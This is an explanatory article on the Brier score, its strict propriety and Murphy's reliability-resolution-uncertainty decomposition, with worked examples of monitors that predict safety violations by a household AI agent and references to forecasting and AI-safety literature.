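# The Brier score and its reliability-resolution decomposition for predicted probabilities of safety outcomes

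## Predicted probabilities of unsafe events and the outcomes they are scored on

The Brier score measures the accuracy of predicted probabilities as the average squared difference between each probability and its outcome. An outcome counts as 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In 1973, Allan Murphy split it into reliability, resolution and uncertainty terms that show why a score is good or bad. Researchers now also apply the score to predictions that a machine will do something unsafe.

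*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one such prediction for a household agent, a language model that carries out chores. A user asks the agent to prepare dinner. It puts water on the stove and then gets a second errand, such as fetching a package from the porch. A safety rule forbids the agent to leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor watches the run and estimates the chance that the agent will keep to the rule, given the state so far.

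Suppose the monitor puts that chance at 90%, and so the chance of a violation at 10%. Eight minutes later the agent returns and turns off the stove. This outcome is consistent with a prediction of 10%, but also with 1% or 40%. If the agent had stayed away, that would not have refuted the 10% either, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. A single outcome can refute only a prediction of 0 or 1.

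### Terms

The outcome, y, is 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 if it did not. In safety work the event is usually the unsafe one. Wang and colleagues' monitor gives the probability of staying safe, which can be subtracted from 1 to get the probability of an unsafe event. The Brier score is the same either way, since (1 − p) − (1 − y) and p − y have the same square. Someone also has to decide what counts as unsafe. A clock is enough to apply the ten-minute rule, but a human or machine judge has to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and the judge's mistakes end up in the outcomes.

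The predicted probability p is the number between 0 and 1 that a forecaster or system gives for the event before knowing the outcome. The event need not be in the future, as long as the predictor has no access to the answer (Höltgen, 2026, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*).

The base rate is the share of cases in a set in which the event happened. If 6 of 200 runs broke the stove rule, the base rate is 3%. It depends on which runs are in the set, so adding riskier runs raises it.

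A conditional probability is the chance of an event given a stated body of information. Nobody observes it, and it changes with the information. Someone who knows only that the stove is on might put the chance of a violation at 3%, but would put it far higher after learning that the agent has already been on the porch for nine minutes. To get their probabilities, Wang and colleagues reduce each moment of a recorded run to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and count how often one combination of facts follows another. In their example, 31 of the 184 recorded steps from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on", or 16.85%. Using different facts would have changed the counts and therefore the probability.

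Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The statistician Philip Dawid illustrates it in *On Individual Risk* (2014) with a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both are defensible, and they will usually differ. Adding more detail about Karl doesn't settle which to use, because the group of people who match him shrinks until it contains only Karl. Dawid also asks whether the actress Angelina Jolie was right to read the 87% risk of breast cancer she reported in 2013 as her own risk. The figure appears to come from a genetics company's statement about people with mutations in certain genes. Höltgen answers that she was right to, provided one remembers that the number depends on the method used to calculate it and is not a property of her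 that the doctors discovered.

Hoessly and Dawid disagree about whether each event has a true probability. Hoessly (2025), in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, follows the usual statistical convention and treats every outcome as the flip of a biased coin whose chance of heads is the true probability. Dawid sees no need to assume that such a probability exists. The disagreement makes little difference to scoring, because both compare predictions with outcomes, and Hoessly agrees that nobody can observe the true probability for an individual case.

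### Testing a collection of predictions

According to Höltgen, a single event either happens or doesn't, so the difference between a prediction of 0.6 and one of 0.9 shows up over many predictions. About 60 of 100 events given a probability of 0.6 should happen, and about 90 of 100 events given 0.9. This agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration.

No single run can contradict the stove monitor's prediction of a 10% chance of a violation, but many runs together can test it. If the monitor makes that prediction for each of 100 independent runs, and the predictions are right, there should be about 10 violations, with a standard deviation of 3. Twelve violations would be no cause for concern, but 30 would be very hard to reconcile with the predictions.

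Calibration has weaker and stronger versions. Höltgen's basic definition requires only that the predictions in a set add up to the number of events that happened. The more common version, and the one meant by "calibration" from here on, requires agreement within each group of equal predictions, so that events given a 20% probability happen 20% of the time. Brier made this comparison for a series of 85 rain forecasts. Rain was more frequent after higher forecasts, following 7% of those below 20% and half of those at 80% or more, but the forecaster was much too confident at the top of the scale.

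Even the stronger version is easy to satisfy without much knowledge. Dawid imagines a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, and so is one with a crystal ball who says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one. The first forecaster fails a check of only the odd-numbered days, because it always rains on those days and the forecast is still 50%. Dawid extends this check to every subset of days that one could pick out using the forecaster's own information. If two forecasters with the same information pass all of these checks, their predictions must converge as the record lengthens. Outcomes can therefore nearly determine individual probabilities, relative to a body of information, but only in the limit of an endless record.

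The guarantees are weaker with finite data. Calibration is an average, and *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020) notes that it does not guarantee that any one prediction is correct. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that if no case repeats exactly, no procedure can verify a non-randomizing forecaster's calibration case by case, except by trivially loose standards.

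Comparing two forecasters is easier than verifying that a single forecaster knows the true probabilities. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) cites a 2003 result by Sandroni that if an expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass a test, a suitable algorithm can pass it without knowing them, whatever the outcomes. But if two forecasters keep disagreeing, enough outcomes will show that at least one is wrong. If one gives each of 200 runs a 10% probability of a violation and the other gives 30%, the first expects about 20 violations and the second about 60.

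### The Brier score

For n predictions p₁, …, pₙ with outcomes y₁, …, yₙ, the Brier score is

BS = (1/n) × [(p₁ − y₁)² + … + (pₙ − yₙ)²].

Here is the calculation for four invented runs of the household agent.

| Run | Predicted probability of a violation | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.1 | 1 | 0.81 |

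The squared differences add up to 1.02, and dividing by 4 gives a Brier score of 0.255. Run D accounts for most of that score. If run D had ended safely, its squared difference would have been 0.01 and the Brier score 0.055. The 10% prediction for run D might have been excellent in either case, so a score from four predictions is very weak evidence of how good the predictions were.

The Brier score ranges from 0, when every event that happened was given a probability of 1 and every event that did not was given 0, to 1, when every prediction was the opposite. Always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. Always predicting the base rate r gives r − r², which is 0.09 for a base rate of 10% and about 0.01 for a base rate of 1%. So when unsafe events are rare, a forecaster can get a very low Brier score without distinguishing between cases. The score is strictly proper, which means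 that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe.

Hoessly ran simulations to show how much the Brier score depends on the cases being predicted. Predicted probabilities of osteoporosis that were 0.1 too high got a median score of 0.064, while exactly correct probabilities of smoking got 0.168. The wrong probabilities scored better because osteoporosis was rarer (7% of people in the data had it, while 26.3% smoked) and people's risks of it were closer to zero. A low score therefore doesn't prove that predictions are calibrated, and comparing scores makes most sense when the predictions are about the same cases.

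Published scores also follow two conventions. Brier's original formula adds up the squared differences for every possible class of outcome, including "no rain" as well as "rain". For run A, this gives (0.1 − 0)² for a violation plus (0.9 − 1)² for no violation, or 0.02 instead of 0.01. With two classes, the original score ranges from 0 to 2 and is always twice the score now commonly used for binary events. Brier's example of ten rain forecasts has a score of 0.19, which would be 0.095 under the current convention.

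### Accuracy at a threshold

A simpler way to grade predictions is to pick a threshold, usually 0.5, count every probability above it as a prediction of "unsafe", and report the share of correct predictions. This ignores how far each probability is from the threshold. If a run turns out safe, predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 each count as one mistake, but their Brier scores are 0.26 and 0.98.

Converting probabilities to yes/no answers at a threshold of 0.5 loses the most information when unsafe events are rare, because sensible predictions may then all fall below 0.5. If 2% of runs end in a violation, a system that always answers "safe" is 98% accurate. A system that gives 0.4 to the dangerous runs and 0.001 to the rest has the same accuracy, but only the second system helps someone decide which runs to stop.

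People also need different thresholds. Höltgen gives the example of someone who loses one unit of utility by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and three by getting caught in the rain without one. That person should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. By the same arithmetic, an operator who thinks a violation is 99 times as bad as a needless interruption should stop the agent whenever the chance of a violation is above 1%. Both can apply their own thresholds to calibrated probabilities, but not to forecasts already converted to yes or no at 0.5. Hoessly therefore treats classification as a second step, to be judged separately from the probabilities.

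### One-off events, similar cases and re-runs

How much outcomes can reveal depends on what kind of event the prediction concerns.

Some events happen only once. In May 2011 Barack Obama described the chance that Osama bin Laden had been in the compound that American troops raided as "a 55/45 situation". Bin Laden was there, so the prediction gets a Brier score of 0.2025, but there is no set of comparable raids against which to check the 55%. A forecaster can still build up a record by answering many unrelated questions, because Dawid's account of calibration does not require the events to be of the same type. Höltgen is wary of relying on this for a handful of grave decisions, because so few predictions cannot be expected to be calibrated, but still thinks that a good record gives some reason to trust the next prediction.

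Other events belong to a large set of similar cases, such as rainy days, patients with the same mutation, or answers from one chatbot. Each case happens only once, so predictions can only be tested across the group. The choice of group matters a great deal, because a monitor may be calibrated over all household chores but badly miscalibrated for cooking.

Some events, unlike the course of a patient's illness, can be re-run from the same starting point. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can produce different continuations of the same text. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for judging agents on one run or a few, and proposes measuring the probability that a run is safe. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, includes repeated runs of the same scenario and attack, and can restart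 a run from a recorded snapshot to explore another branch.

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) use re-runs to estimate a conditional probability directly in *ProbGuard* (a different system from Wang and colleagues' *ProbGuard*). They stop a language model after the first few tokens (word fragments) of an answer and sample 16 continuations from that point. A judge model labels each one safe or unsafe, and their system learns to predict the unsafe share. This share is a much better estimate of the true probability than a single outcome, but it is still imprecise. If the true probability is 10%, the share has a standard error of 7.5 percentage points, and if the true probability is 1%, all 16 continuations will be safe about 85% of the time. The estimate also applies only to that model, starting text and judge.

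Huang and colleagues also report a "Brier score", but they compute it against these shares, which makes it much smaller. If 4 of 16 continuations are unsafe and the prediction was 0.2, the squared difference from the share of 0.25 is 0.0025. Scored on the 16 individual outcomes, the same prediction gets 0.19, because even a perfect prediction of 0.25 would score 0.1875. Their result of 0.0141 for one model and dataset is therefore not comparable with a Brier score computed from yes-or-no outcomes.

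## Brier's 1950 score and why an honest probability scores best

Meteorologists had been arguing for more than fifty years about how to grade weather forecasts when Brier published his score. Brier described a common objection to grading, that the forecasts with the best grades were not always the most useful. Forecasters could ignore the grading system, or they could "hedge" by issuing whatever forecast would earn a good grade, even if they expected different weather.

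Suppose a weather service deducts three points from a forecaster's score for failing to announce a storm and one point for a false alarm. A forecaster who thinks a storm has a 30% chance expects to lose 0.7 points if she announces it and 0.9 points if she doesn't. She therefore announces a storm she considers unlikely, and her listeners can't tell whether she expects one or is protecting her score.

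Brier doubted that any system could remove this temptation for every kind of forecast, but he thought it possible for forecasts that state probabilities. He argued from the case of a forecaster who states the same probability every time. In his example it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. On the current convention, always stating 0.3 scores 0.21, always stating 0.2 scores 0.22, and always stating 0 scores 0.30. In general, a constant forecast c scores (c − r)² + r(1 − r), where r is the observed frequency of rain, and this is lowest when c = r. A forecaster who can't tell one day from another should therefore state the usual frequency of rain instead of announcing "no rain" every day. The real forecasts scored even lower, at 0.095, because the forecaster could tell some of the occasions apart.

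The Weather Bureau tried the score for several months on forecasts of rain over six-hour periods. Some people objected at first, which Brier attributed mostly to misunderstanding and to disappointment at how rarely anyone could predict rain with much certainty. He also warned that forecasters who wrote down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, would not improve their scores. He did not prove this for forecasts that vary from case to case, but the proof is short.

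### The proof of strict propriety

Suppose an event has probability q and a forecaster states p. The event happens with probability q, and the squared difference is then (1 − p)². It fails to happen with probability 1 − q, and the squared difference is then p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Stating q is therefore the only way to get the best expected score, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. The same holds for a series of predictions, because the total is a sum with a separate term for each prediction.

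The remaining part, q(1 − q), is the lowest expected score that any choice of p can achieve. It is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability q. It is largest, at 0.25, when q = 0.5, and is zero only when the event is certain or impossible.

The table compares four answers for an event with a 10% chance, using the Brier score and absolute error (the distance between p and the outcome).

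| Stated probability | Expected squared difference | Expected absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.1125 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

If a forecaster believes a hazard has a probability of 0.1, reporting 0.1 gives an expected Brier score of 0.09, the lowest any forecast can achieve. Reporting 0 raises the expected score to 0.10, and reporting 0.3 raises it to 0.13.

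The Brier score penalizes small errors only mildly. Hoessly points out that misstating a probability by 0.1 in either direction adds only 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true probability is. Stating 0 for a 10% hazard therefore adds only 0.01, and stating 0 for a 1% hazard adds only 0.0001. For the 10% hazard, stating 0 even gives a better expected score than stating 25% (0.10 versus 0.1125, where lower is better), although many people would prefer the exaggerated warning. Strict propriety guarantees that the honest probability has the best expected score, but it does not rank wrong answers by the harm they would do. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but its penalty for stating 0 is infinite if the event happens.

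### Why absolute error rewards denial

Absolute error looks like the simpler way to measure the distance between a prediction and an outcome. Its expected value is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p.

This is a straight line in p. If q is below 0.5, the line slopes upward, so the best answer is 0 even when the hazard is real. If q is above 0.5, the best answer is 1, and at exactly 0.5 all answers score the same.

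If 100 of 1,000 runs of the household agent end in a violation, a monitor that always gives 0 has a total absolute error of 100, or 1 for each violation. A monitor that always gives the correct probability, 0.1, has a total of 180, with 90 from the violations and 90 from the 900 safe runs. With squared errors, the first monitor still totals 100, but the correct one totals 81 + 9 = 90. Training a monitor to minimise absolute error would therefore push its predictions to 0 for every hazard with a probability below 0.5.

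*Evaluating probability forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) and *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) both classify absolute error as improper. The 2021 paper classifies accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 as proper but not strictly proper, which places it between absolute error and the Brier score. When a hazard has a 10% probability, no forecast has a better expected accuracy than the honest 0.1, but 0.4 does equally well because it is on the same side of the threshold.

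Grading forecasters on calibration alone would not ensure that they are honest either. Lai and colleagues cite the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg, who observed that a forecast can be calibrated without matching what the forecaster believes. Someone who is sure it will rain tomorrow can stay calibrated by stating the usual frequency of rain, but should expect a worse Brier score for doing so.

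### Scoring predictions without knowing q

The proof uses q, which nobody observes. Outcomes can stand in for it when two forecasters predict the same events. If they state a and b, and the outcome is y, the difference between their scores is

(a − y)² − (b − y)² = a² − b² − 2(a − b)y.

Both squares contain y², so it cancels and leaves an expression that is linear in y. The average of y is q, and putting q in place of y gives the expected difference:

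a² − b² − 2(a − b)q = (a − q)² − (b − q)².

The difference between two forecasters' scores is thus an unbiased estimate of the difference in their squared distances from q, because the unknown floor cancels. A single forecaster's score overestimates the squared distance from q by the floor, q − q², on average. This is because y is 0 or 1, so y² equals y and averages q rather than q².

Lai and colleagues prove that the average score difference approaches the average difference in squared distances as predictions accumulate. The result holds even if every event has a different probability and forecasters learn from earlier outcomes. The remaining error is roughly normally distributed, so one can calculate a confidence interval.

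They apply this to forecasts of rain in Queens, New York, which the US National Weather Service issued one to seven days ahead between June 2007 and March 2009. The one-day forecasts had a Brier score of 0.125. The two-day forecasts scored 0.021 worse (95% interval ±0.010), so they were further from the actual probabilities by a margin that chance would not easily explain. The five-day forecasts scored 0.010 worse than the four-day forecasts (±0.011), a difference that could be due to chance. These comparisons don't show how much of the 0.125 was forecasting error and how much would have remained if the forecasts had matched the actual probabilities.

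Estimating the floor, q(1 − q), requires more than one outcome per probability, because a single outcome y is either 0 or 1, and substituting it for q always gives zero. Lai and colleagues' method requires groups of events with the same probability, such as loans that a bank has sorted by risk. If the event happened in a fraction f of the m cases in a group, then m × f(1 − f)/(m − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the floor. Subtracting it from the Brier score gives an estimate of the squared distance between the predictions and q.

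Two re-runs of a language model from the same text would make such a group. If exactly one is unsafe, the estimate is 0.5, and if both or neither are unsafe, it is 0. Over many pairs, these estimates average to q(1 − q). But if the cases in a group have different probabilities, the estimated floor tends to be too high, which makes the predictions look better than they are.

### How the worse forecaster can win

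Forecasting the true probability gives the best expected score, but it can still score worse than another forecast on a single run. Suppose the chance of a violation is 10% on every run, monitor A always gives 0.1, and monitor B always gives 0.3. On a safe run, A's score is better by 0.08. On a violation, B's score is better by 0.32, even though A gave the correct probability. A's average advantage is 0.9 × 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.04, which is the squared difference between B's forecast and the true probability.

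*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) studies this set-up for rare events. When both forecasts are constant, the score difference on each run can take only two values, so the outcomes affect its average only through the observed frequency of violations. A leads if violations occur in fewer than 20% of runs, halfway between the two predictions. B leads 10% of the time after one run, about 7% of the time after 10 runs, and less than 0.1% of the time after 100 runs.

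For rarer events, the wrong forecaster can stay ahead much longer. If each run has a 1% chance of a violation, a monitor that always gives 0 scores 0.0001 better on each safe run than one that always gives 0.01. It loses its lead at the first violation, where it scores about 0.02 worse. But 50 runs will contain no violation about 60% of the time, and the monitor that always gives 0 will then have the better score.

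### What the probability q refers to

People who accept all of this algebra still disagree about what q is.

Dawid describes a personal view of probability, whose best-known proponent was the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. On this view, a probability is the odds at which a particular person would bet, given what that person knows, and there are no unknown probabilities to discover. The proof of strict propriety still holds because it uses only the forecaster's own belief. If a forecaster believes the chance is b, then by that belief the expected score for stating p is (p − b)² + b(1 − b), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p = b.

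The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to report their beliefs honestly, but it doesn't ensure that those beliefs are accurate. A forecaster who believes that 60% of runs will end in a violation should state 0.6 and expect a score of 0.24. If only 10% of runs do, his score will average 0.34. The incentive also depends on the forecaster caring about the score, and a company that wants to release a product may have stronger reasons to understate a risk.

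De Finetti also showed how personal probabilities connect to frequencies. Suppose someone thinks the order of a series of coin tosses is irrelevant, so that any two sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely. Dawid calls it remarkable that this person must then be certain that the share of heads will settle to some limit. If the person learned that limit, they would have to use it as their probability for each toss. Before learning it, someone who sees 75 heads in the first 100 tosses may well move from 50% to about 75% for the next one. The tosses need not be identical, but the argument fails if the person knows something that distinguishes them.

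Others define q as a frequency, either the share of similar cases in which the event happens or the limit of that share over endless repetitions. Data can then estimate q. But nobody can observe an endless series, and applying the limit to one case requires that case to match the others in every relevant way. The reference class problem also remains. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, concludes from conflicting medical predictions that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the individuals in a population.

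Even in an endless series, the long-run frequency may be the wrong probability for a particular case. Dawid imagines a student who keeps retaking an exam, gaining confidence with each pass and losing it with each failure. He models the attempts as draws from an urn that starts with one red ball for a pass and one green ball for a failure. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The chance of failing the first attempt is one half, but the long-run share of failures may settle anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, depending largely on luck in the early draws. It would be odd to treat that share as the student's risk of failing his first attempt, since it results from his luck in later ones.

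A third group of philosophers holds that each event has an objective chance, or propensity, that exists regardless of what anyone knows. David Lewis argued that someone who learns only that an event has a 60% chance of happening should be 60% confident that it will happen. Dawid notes that this principle provides no method for finding the chance.

For scoring, it is most useful to treat q as a conditional probability, which depends on the information used. Someone with enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air might predict a coin toss perfectly, and q would then be 0 or 1. Dawid has some sympathy for the reply that nobody intends q to use that much detail, but he sees no reason to assume that a person's risk of dying within a year settles on one value as sensible details are added.

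The lowest expected Brier score a forecaster can achieve also depends on the information available. Nakatani and Hashimoto (2026) call this minimum "irreducible uncertainty" in *Brier-UDAM for Paired Prediction-Rule Comparisons*, but they define it relative to a fixed set of predictors. They show that if forecasters make the best use of what they know, extra information lowers the expected Brier score by exactly as much as it increases the variance of the predictions.

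Suppose half of the household agent's runs include an outdoor errand, and the chance of a violation is 18% in those runs and 2% in the rest, or 10% overall. A monitor without information about the errand does best by predicting 0.1, for an expected score of 0.09. A monitor with that information predicts 0.18 or 0.02, for an expected score of 0.0836. The improvement of 0.0064 is 0.08 squared, the variance of the better-informed predictions.

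The comparison between monitors A and B doesn't depend on which q one uses. If q is 0.1 on every run, their squared distances from it are 0 and 0.04. If q is 0.18 on half the runs and 0.02 on the other half, the average squared distances are 0.0064 and 0.0464. The difference is 0.04 in both cases, and it stays the same for any richer body of information, including one that determines every outcome. People who disagree about the nature of probability, and so about how far each forecaster was from the truth, can therefore still agree about which one did better.

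### Reconciling conflicting probabilities

Two models may have the same Brier score and still give one person very different risks. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein prove in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that if the models' proponents accept the same data, the outcomes that show one of the models to be wrong also show how to improve it.

Their procedure starts with the cases in which the two models' predictions differ by more than a chosen tolerance. It splits these cases by which model's prediction is higher, since otherwise the disagreements could average out. In at least one of the two groups, the models' average predictions differ clearly and there are enough cases to measure how often the event happens. The observed frequency cannot match both averages. The procedure then picks the model with the larger gap between its average prediction and the observed frequency, weighting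 the gap by group size, and shifts all of that model's predictions for the group by the gap.

Suppose the models disagree on 40% of runs, where one predicts a 10% chance of a violation and the other 30%, and violations occur in 28% of those runs. The procedure raises the lower predictions by 18 percentage points, to 28%. This reduces that model's Brier score by the share of runs affected times the squared change, or 0.4 × 0.18² ≈ 0.013. The models now differ by 2 percentage points. If that difference is within the tolerance, the procedure stops. Otherwise, it repeats.

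The corrections must eventually end, because each one lowers a Brier score by at least a fixed amount and a Brier score cannot fall below zero. If the goal is for the models to differ by more than 10 percentage points in fewer than 10% of cases, and both start with a Brier score of 0.09, the proof limits the number of corrections to at most 2,880. The amount of data required does not depend on how complicated the models are. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is about 100 times the amount needed to measure the event's frequency in a single group containing 10% of the cases. The data must be new to both models and come from the population in which people will use them.

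The result guarantees that forecasters will agree, but they may still be wrong, as Roth and colleagues stress by comparing two worlds. In one, rain has a 50% chance every day. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time, so each day's probability is 0 or 1. No one could use rainfall records to tell these worlds apart. A forecaster who always states 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 in both. That is the lowest expected score possible in the first world, but in the second all of it is error, because the true probabilities would score 0. Two such forecasters would already agree, so the procedure would not change their predictions. Only a third forecaster who made better predictions could show that they were missing something.

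The guarantee also doesn't cover every individual. If the reconciled models agree for 99% of people, someone called Kasey may be in the other 1% and still receive two conflicting risk predictions. Roth and colleagues admit that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They suggest that such cases are few enough for institutions to refer them to a panel of experts or to use whichever prediction is more favourable to the person. In safety work, the cautious equivalent would be to act on the higher predicted risk.

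### Misreadings of the score

Hoessly calls a model perfect if it states every true probability. Such a model has a Brier score above 0 unless all of those probabilities are 0 or 1, though many people assume that a perfect forecaster would score 0. In Hoessly's simulations, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect predictions had a median score of 0.167. Brier did call 0 the score for "perfect forecasting", but he meant predicting every outcome correctly with certainty. Hoessly regards an observed score of 0 as a likely sign of overfitting or another error, since it requires a model to predict only 0s and 1s and never be wrong.

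Even a model that gives everyone's true risk may score only slightly better than predicting the base rate for everyone. When Hoessly simulated osteoporosis in samples of 1,000 people, predicting the true risks improved the Brier score by a median of only 0.011 over the base rate. In about 2% of samples of 300 people, the true risks scored worse than the base rate. A disappointing score can therefore result from cases that are hard to tell apart rather than from bad predictions.

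When two forecasters predict the same events, the one with the lower Brier score may be worse calibrated. In Dawid's example of rain every other day, a forecaster who always states 50% is calibrated and scores 0.25. Another states 80% before every wet day and 20% before every dry one. This forecaster has a lower score, 0.04, but is not calibrated, because it always rains after a forecast of 80% and never after one of 20%.

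Predictions with different errors can have the same Brier score. Hoessly simulated one set of predictions that were all 0.1 too high, and another in which half were 0.1 too high and half 0.1 too low. With true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, both sets had a median Brier score of 0.176. The first set's predictions exceeded the observed frequency by about 0.095 on average, while the second set's errors cancelled out.

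Nakatani and Hashimoto found similar cancellation in real data on hospital readmission within 30 days. They divided the difference between two models' scores into parts due to average bias, the spread of the predictions, and how errors varied with a patient's risk. Models with similar Brier scores differed much more in the last two parts, but in opposite directions, so these differences mostly cancelled in the total.

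## Murphy's 1973 decomposition into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A forecaster can get a poor Brier score by failing to tell dangerous runs from safe ones, or by telling them apart well but assigning the wrong probabilities. Better information would help with the first fault, and adjusting the probabilities is enough to fix the second. Murphy's decomposition separates the two faults by grouping the cases that received the same prediction and computing how often the event happened in each group.

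*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) traces the first split of the Brier score to the meteorologist Frederick Sanders in 1963. Sanders thought of forecasting as sorting cases into groups by how likely the event is, then assigning each group a probability. One term of his split measured errors in those probabilities. The other measured how mixed the outcomes were within the groups, which depends on both the sorting and the cases. If violations are very rare, this term will be small even when the forecaster sorts badly, because nearly every run in every group will be safe.

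Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, kept the existing measure of the gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, changing only its scale, and called it reliability. He replaced the measure of how mixed the outcomes are among cases given the same forecast with two terms. The uncertainty term depends only on the outcomes, and the new resolution term measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcome frequencies.

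### Deriving the three terms

Murphy's derivation was long and partly geometrical. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008) give a shorter one based on averages within groups in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, and the steps here are similar to theirs.

Suppose there are n cases, and n_k of them received the prediction p_k. Let f_k be the share of those cases in which the event happened, and let r be the base rate over all n cases.

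The first step is to find the average squared difference within one group. It is (1 − p_k)² for the share f_k of cases in which the event happened, and p_k² for the rest. The average is therefore

f_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − f_k)p_k² = (p_k − f_k)² + f_k(1 − f_k).

This is the same algebra as in the proof of strict propriety, with the observed frequency f_k in place of the unknown probability q.

The next step is to average over the groups, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the cases, w_k = n_k/n. With Σ for the sum over all groups, this gives

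BS = Σ w_k(p_k − f_k)² + Σ w_k f_k(1 − f_k).

These are Sanders's two terms. The second is the average variance of the outcomes within the groups.

The last step splits that second term. The weighted average of the f_k is the base rate r, so

Σ w_k(f_k − r)² = Σ w_k f_k² − r².

Subtracting this from r(1 − r) leaves r − Σ w_k f_k², which equals Σ w_k f_k(1 − f_k). In other words, the variance within groups is the total variance of the outcomes minus the variance between groups. Putting this into the previous formula gives Murphy's decomposition:

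BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where

- reliability = Σ w_k(p_k − f_k)²
- resolution = Σ w_k(f_k − r)²
- uncertainty = r(1 − r).

The reliability term is the average squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome's observed frequency in the group of cases given that prediction. It is zero when the predictions are calibrated, so lower is better despite the name. The resolution term is the average squared difference between the groups' observed frequencies and the base rate, and higher is better. Resolution cannot exceed uncertainty, because uncertainty equals resolution plus the variance within the groups, which cannot be negative.

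### Three forecasters and 1,000 runs

Suppose the household agent completes 1,000 runs and 100 of them end in a violation. The base rate is 0.1, so the uncertainty term is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, regardless of who predicts these runs.

Forecaster A uses three probabilities. The table shows what happened after each one and how much each group contributes to the terms.

| Prediction | Runs | Unsafe runs | Frequency | Reliability | Resolution |
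|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 32 | 0.04 | 0.80 × 0.01² = 0.00008 | 0.80 × 0.06² = 0.00288 |
| 0.20 | 150 | 33 | 0.22 | 0.15 × 0.02² = 0.00006 | 0.15 × 0.12² = 0.00216 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.05 × 0.10² = 0.00050 | 0.05 × 0.60² = 0.01800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.00064 | 0.02304 |

A's Brier score is 0.00064 − 0.02304 + 0.09 = 0.0676. Averaging the squared differences over all 1,000 runs gives the same result. They sum to 30.8 for the first group, 25.8 for the second and 11.0 for the third, for a total of 67.6, and 67.6 / 1,000 = 0.0676.

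The 50 runs with a prediction of 0.60 account for 78% of A's resolution. They are only 5% of the runs, but they contain 35 of the 100 violations.

These numbers also show why Murphy's change was useful. Sanders's second term for A is 0.09 − 0.02304 = 0.06696. A forecaster who gave every run the same probability would have almost the same value on an easier set of runs with a base rate of about 7.2%. Murphy's version gives that forecaster a resolution of zero, compared with 0.02304 for A.

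Forecaster B predicts 0.10 for every run. All 1,000 runs form one group, and the outcome's frequency in that group is also 0.10, so B's reliability and resolution terms are both zero. B is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09.

Forecaster C sorts the runs into the same three groups as A but exaggerates the differences between them, saying 0.01, 0.45 and 0.95. C's resolution is therefore also 0.02304, because the formula for resolution contains only the groups' sizes and frequencies. The reliability term is

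0.80 × 0.03² + 0.15 × 0.23² + 0.05 × 0.25² = 0.01178,

which is 18 times as large as A's. C's Brier score is 0.01178 − 0.02304 + 0.09 = 0.07874. This is still better than B's, even though B is calibrated and C is badly overconfident.

### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each predicted probability with the observed frequency of the outcome in past cases that received that prediction. For C, it changes 0.01 to 0.04, 0.45 to 0.22 and 0.95 to 0.70. This removes the reliability term and leaves the other two unchanged, so the score falls from 0.07874 to 0.06696. A's predictions change to the same three values, and its score improves slightly, from 0.0676 to 0.06696. B stays the same because its only prediction already equals the observed frequency.

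Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in checking weather forecasts, also say that a statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but can't improve resolution. To improve its resolution, B would need information that distinguishes one run from another.

The figure of 0.06696 is a best case because the frequencies come from the same 1,000 runs used to compute the score. In practice, an operator would calculate the frequencies from past runs and apply them to new runs, whose frequencies will differ somewhat. The correction could even make the predictions worse if the agent or its tasks had changed.

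Errors that barely change C's Brier score can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose an operator considers a violation 49 times as bad as a needless interruption, and so stops every run with a chance of a violation above 2%. C predicts 0.01 for the 800 runs in the first group, so the operator lets them all continue, and 32 end in a violation. That is as bad as 1,568 needless interruptions, while stopping all 800 runs would have caused only 768. Yet the error in this group's prediction adds only 0.00072 to C's Brier score. Recalibration would raise the prediction to 0.04, and the operator would then stop the runs.

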